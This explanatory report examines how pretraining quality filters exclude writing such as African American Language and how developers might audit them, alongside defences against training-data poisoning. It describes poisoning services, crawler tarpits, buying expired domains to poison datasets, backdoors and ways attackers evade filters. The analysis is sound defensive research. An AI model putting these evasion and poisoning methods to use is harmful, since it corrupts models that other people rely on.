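Developers can reduce exclusion by changing how they use quality scores. To counter poisoning, they mostly need to check things the scores don't measure, such as where a page came from and whether its claims are true. Researchers have tested few of these methods directly, so the support for several of them comes from arithmetic and related experiments.

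### Counting who gets through

A retention audit compares the share of each group's pages that a filter keeps. Developers can run one before they train anything. Suppose that a classifier scores a million pages in White Mainstream English (WME) and 10,000 in African American Language (AAL), with these invented results:

| Variety | Pages scored | Pages kept | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WME | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
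| AAL | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

The retention ratio is 4% / 10% = 0.4, where 1 would mean parity. The developer could restore parity by setting a lower threshold for AAL pages that keeps the top 10%, or 1,000 pages. The extra 600 pages would make the dataset only 0.6% larger, so they probably wouldn't hurt the model much even if they were poor training text.

But the dialect labels come from an unreliable detector. Suppose that only 40% of the pages it flags contain AAL, about the share that annotators found in C4. The 10,000 flagged pages then consist of 4,000 in AAL and 6,000 others, such as lists of rappers' names, and the measured rate is an average of the two:

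4% = 0.4 × (retention of AAL pages) + 0.6 × (retention of mislabelled pages)

The real ratio depends on how many mislabelled pages the filter keeps. The last column assumes that the 600 extra pages have the same mix as the 400 already kept:

| Mislabelled pages kept | AAL pages kept | Real ratio | Real ratio with the separate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 of 4,000 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 340 of 4,000 | 0.85 | 2.1 |
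| 6% | 40 of 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

In every row, the audit would show a ratio of 0.4 before the change and 1.0 after it. The developer could be correcting a gap that doesn't exist or leaving most of a large gap in place.

Developers can have native speakers of African American Language (AAL) read a random sample of the pages a detector flags as AAL, then audit the filter only on the pages they confirm. If they read 1,000 pages and confirm 400, and the filter keeps 16 of those, the retention rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 6.4%. That would be enough to establish a real gap. The workload is also realistic, since the three annotators for *Data Caricatures* judged 1,054 texts. The audit would still miss any AAL that the detector doesn't flag.

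Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, offer a partial template for reporting such results. They audited four harm filters and reported each group's flag rate with a confidence interval and a comparison to a reference group. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't show how likely an ordinary page is to survive filtering. To measure that, a retention audit should count every page that reaches the filter.

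The team also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of the ones a filter had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure for typical flagged text may be lower.

Even if a filter keeps the same share of each group's writing, the model may not work equally well for each group, so developers need to test the model too. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on training data for models that process images, cites an experiment in which researchers kept only image-text pairs in English. Scores on Western-centred tests rose, but performance for under-represented socioeconomic groups fell. *Data Caricatures* recommends adding African American Language to developers' benchmarks, because those benchmarks influence which data developers keep.

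### Thresholds by genre or language

A developer can sometimes close a gap between dialects without labelling anyone's dialect. Suppose that the whole gap in the audit comes from genre, again with invented numbers:

| Genre | Retention rate | Share of WME pages | Share of AAL pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 12% | 80% | 20% |
| Conversation | 2% | 20% | 80% |

The filter treats the two varieties identically within each genre, but it keeps 10% of WME pages (0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2%) and 4% of AAL pages (0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2%). If the developer keeps the top 10% of each genre instead, both rates become 10%. For a fixed amount of training text, this replaces some high-scoring news with lower-scoring conversation. If the filter also scores AAL lower within a genre, the change doesn't remove that part of the gap.

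The closest published example of topic thresholds is Dolma 3, which uses separate curves for 24 topics. But its developers set each topic's share by benchmark results, which favoured science and technology, so topic thresholds can also increase exclusion.

The best evidence for separate thresholds comes from Turki and colleagues, who concluded from their benchmark results in French, Spanish and Arabic that the best retention rate depends on the language. This is evidence that a single threshold wastes useful text, but not that separate thresholds treat writers more fairly.

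### Combining classifiers

Developers can also keep a page if any one of several classifiers scores it highly, as in Nemotron-CC. Whether this helps an excluded group depends on what the classifiers learned. Suppose that three classifiers each keep 10% of WME pages and 4% of AAL pages, and that their decisions are independent. Together they keep

- 1 − 0.90³ = 27.1% of WME pages
- 1 − 0.96³ = 11.5% of AAL pages

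The ratio is 0.43, hardly better than the 0.4 from one classifier. If there are instead only two classifiers, and the second reverses the first's rates by keeping 4% of WME pages and 10% of AAL pages, both varieties are kept at the same rate, 1 − 0.90 × 0.96 = 13.6%.

Most of the filters in *Data Caricatures* gave pages in African American Language lower average scores, so adding more of the existing classifiers would probably do little. A developer would therefore need a reference corpus that differs from the usual ones, such as transcribed interviews.

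*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) gives some support for the idea that what a classifier has learned matters more than how many classifiers are used. It compares a filter built for Romanian with JQL, a multilingual method that combines three scores. Further training on data selected by either method improved a Llama 2 model, but the Romanian filter's data improved it more. The comparison doesn't cover dialects or groups of writers.

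### Lower weights in place of deletion

Instead of deleting low-scoring pages, a developer can include a random fraction of them. Take the original audit again and suppose that every page above the threshold appears once:

| Fraction of low-scoring pages included | Retention ratio | Low-scoring share of the final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.50 | 15% |
| 20% | 0.83 | 64% |

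Down-weighting low-scoring pages can ensure that no kind of writing disappears completely, but the ratio gets close to 1 only when those pages make up most of the dataset.

Keeping low-quality text may do less harm as developers use more computation. In one experiment, Mohri and colleagues added documents made of random strings of letters to the training data. The added text clearly hurt a model with 15 million parameters, but larger models, given enough training, performed almost as well as they did without it. Nobody seems to have tested whether down-weighting documents instead of deleting them improves a model's understanding of any dialect.

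### Rewriting pages that score badly

Developers can have a language model rewrite pages they would otherwise discard, so that they can still use the information in them. If a model turned "lol the council put off the vote again, I knew it" into "The council postponed the vote again", the new version would keep the event but lose the blogger's exasperation, which is evidence of what at least one resident thought of the council.

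Rewriting dialect can also change its meaning. "He be driving" means that he drives regularly, so a rewriter that "corrects" it to "He is driving" changes a habit into something he is doing now. A better rewriter would preserve the meaning, but the rewritten text would still contain no example of how AAL speakers express it.

Researchers have measured how rewriting affects quality scores and poisoned text, and the false claims in poisoned text often survive. Nobody seems to have measured how much dialect rewriting removes. Until someone does, the safest approach is to keep the original alongside the rewritten version, as the published Nemotron-CC dataset does for many pages. Keeping both uses more of the training budget, and it only helps if developers train on the originals.

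### Collecting text with the people who write it

None of these methods can recover text that isn't on the web, such as most everyday conversation in AAL, so developers would have to collect it. *Data Caricatures* recommends involving AAL speakers in designing models and curating sources, especially for uses in medicine and law, where African Americans already face worse treatment. It doesn't test this approach. Collecting enough text would be difficult, since the 11,787 passages of conversation the paper used to test filters total less than a million words.

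People may also not want their writing collected. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out that many people whose writing is in training data never consented and may not know it is there. According to Zhang and colleagues, more than a million customers of the web services company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025.

A low quality score does not harm a writer who wants to be left out of the training data. But a quality classifier is a poor substitute for consent, because it discards willing writers' text when it scores badly and keeps unwilling writers' text when it scores well. Before scoring, developers could remove pages whose writers have refused inclusion, then audit the filter on the remaining pages.

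More data can also harm the people it is supposed to help, by exposing private details or spreading caricatures of a dialect. *Data Caricatures* cites research in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in White Mainstream English. Those users may still want a chatbot to understand African American Language, so developers should test understanding separately from the style of the replies.

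### Checking where a page came from

A filter based on a page's source doesn't depend on how well the page is written, so it can stop fluent falsehoods that a quality classifier accepts. Some developers already use one. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes a first filter that excludes known sources of spam, illegal content and harmful material, as well as sites that collect personal data.

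People who poison training data sometimes announce it publicly. Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit for the addresses of sites where people had announced they were running poisoning tools or crawler tarpits. They narrowed 173 candidates to eight that community members said were serving generated text. Common Crawl had stored the tools' output from three of the eight. Developers could monitor such announcements with little effort and exclude the sites, with little risk to ordinary writers if somebody verifies each site first.

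The method misses anyone who doesn't announce a site. It also misses most uses of Poison Fountain, the service that generates text and code with errors, because other website owners can forward its output from their own addresses. Searching for copies of known poison won't work either, since the service generates new output for every request.

A reputable site can become unsafe if its web address expires and an attacker buys it. Zhang's team cite research on two large image-text datasets, which found that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either for about $60 by buying expired addresses that the dataset still listed. Developers should therefore save a site's text when they vet it.

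Source checks can exclude harmless writers again if a developer accepts only sites with an established reputation. The newspaper that reported the postponed bridge vote would probably qualify, but the blogger would be rejected despite having done nothing wrong. Text from reputable publishers is also becoming harder to collect. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully off-limits to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024.

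A blocklist avoids most of this problem because it keeps unknown blogs unless there is evidence against them, but it will let through more new poisoned text than a list of approved sites would.

### Checking claims and running code

Zhang and colleagues also recommend checking factual claims, the functions that code calls and what programs do. Some automated checks would be useless against the poison they studied. In 10.0% of the files from The Stack, a collection of real code, the code tried to import something that a program couldn't find. This happened in 3.0% of Poison Fountain's code, so a filter for this fault would remove a larger share of the real code than of the poison.

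Most of the errors are in what the code does. Annotators found broken logic in 56.7% of the code documents they checked, and misuse of a real function in 57.9%. One program was supposed to save a list if it existed and record an empty value if it didn't, but it did the reverse. The code was syntactically valid, so a developer would have to run it with test data to notice the error. Testing this way is practical for short functions with an obvious purpose, but much harder for a file that needs the rest of a project or a live database.

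Text is harder to check than code because it can't be run. The best language model that Zhang's team tried as a checker agreed only moderately with people. A model that can search for evidence may do better, but using one to check billions of pages would cost far more than running a small classifier.

Fact-checking could also favour well-documented subjects. A checker can look up the capital of France, but it may find no second source for a vote in a small town. If it removes every claim it can't confirm, it will discard much of the local knowledge that only a few people write about. A developer could instead remove only claims that reliable evidence contradicts, though some falsehoods would remain.

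### Do the two aims conflict?

A looser quality threshold lets in more unusual writing and can let in more poison. But it may still reduce the poison's share of the dataset, because ordinary pages can increase even faster. Suppose that a collection holds 1,000 of Poison Fountain's texts and a million ordinary English pages. At the pass rates that Zhang's team measured for DCLM's classifier, the result would be:

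| | DCLM's cut-off | No cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pages kept | 426 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary pages kept | 112,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Poison's share of kept pages | 0.38% | 0.10% |

The relevant row depends on the attack. Removing the cut-off could weaken a false claim by letting in more true statements on the same subject. But it could help an attacker who plants a backdoor, because a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data. The numbers apply only to poison that scores well. A strict threshold is more useful against random tokens, which usually score badly.

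Reducing exclusion and stopping poisoning conflict least when a filter checks the form of a text, such as its punctuation. When Zhang's team removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs from their rebuilt tarpit pages, the share that survived FineWeb's pipeline fell from 91.9% to 16.4%. An attacker can easily add full stops, but a person who writes without them may never know that a rule has excluded their page. Relaxing that rule would weaken protection against a careful attacker very little.

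Mohri and colleagues also warn that false text which looks just like high-quality text could harm a model, although they did not find much of it in Common Crawl. A stricter quality threshold would not remove such text.

The conflict is greater for filters that look for poison directly, because harmless but unusual examples can resemble poisoned ones. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for image-text data that looks for repeated phrases and for examples whose image is similar to one set of examples and whose text is similar to another. Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It also removed clean examples from datasets with no poison, and some attackers who knew the method could evade it.

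Because poison is rare, a filter that catches 98.4% of poisoned pages and loses 5.4% of clean ones would mostly discard harmless text. If it processed a billion web pages, of which 10,000 were poisoned, it would catch 9,840 poisoned pages and discard about 54 million harmless ones. Developers should run a retention audit on their poison filters as well as their quality classifiers, since those 54 million pages might come disproportionately from people who write unusually.

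### What developers have to disclose

Outsiders can't audit a filter that they know nothing about. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including for open models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

| Part of the template | What it asks for | What it reveals about quality filters |
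|---|---|---|
| General information | Broad size range, types of content, languages | Demographic or regional details only if readily available |
| Public datasets | Names of large datasets | The general approach to selection, if the developer used only part of a dataset |
| Crawled data | Types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Which large sites remain, but not which pages the filter removed |
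| Synthetic data | Models that generated training text | Nothing about models used only to clean or enrich data |
| Data processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Nothing, because it excludes "data selection practices" |

The template therefore doesn't require developers to describe a quality classifier, its reference corpus or its threshold. The question about public datasets comes closest, since a developer who used only part of Common Crawl might have to explain in general terms how they chose that part. The Commission says it doesn't ask exactly how developers curate data because it wants to protect confidential business information.

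Regulators and business customers can learn more. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation covering filtering, how the developer selected the data, and methods for detecting bias where applicable. Companies building on a model are also entitled to information about curation methods, according to a copy of the Act from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Developers don't have to publish any of this, so a blogger or a dialect researcher can't rely on it.

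Developers were slow to comply with the public part. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The EU could enforce the rule from 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

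By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. It gave the French company Pleias A+ for both transparency and usefulness, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. These grades mainly measure how well developers completed the template, so a developer could get a perfect grade without disclosing whose writing its quality classifier removed.

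California's AB 2013 (California Legislature, 2024) explicitly requires developers to state whether they cleaned, processed or modified their datasets, and why. It requires little detail, so a sentence about removing low-quality text might be enough. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *California AB 2013*.

Developers have one good reason to keep their classifiers secret, since a poisoner can use a public classifier to test text in advance. But they could publish retention rates by language, genre and dialect without releasing the classifier, and the EU template already has an optional field where these rates could go.
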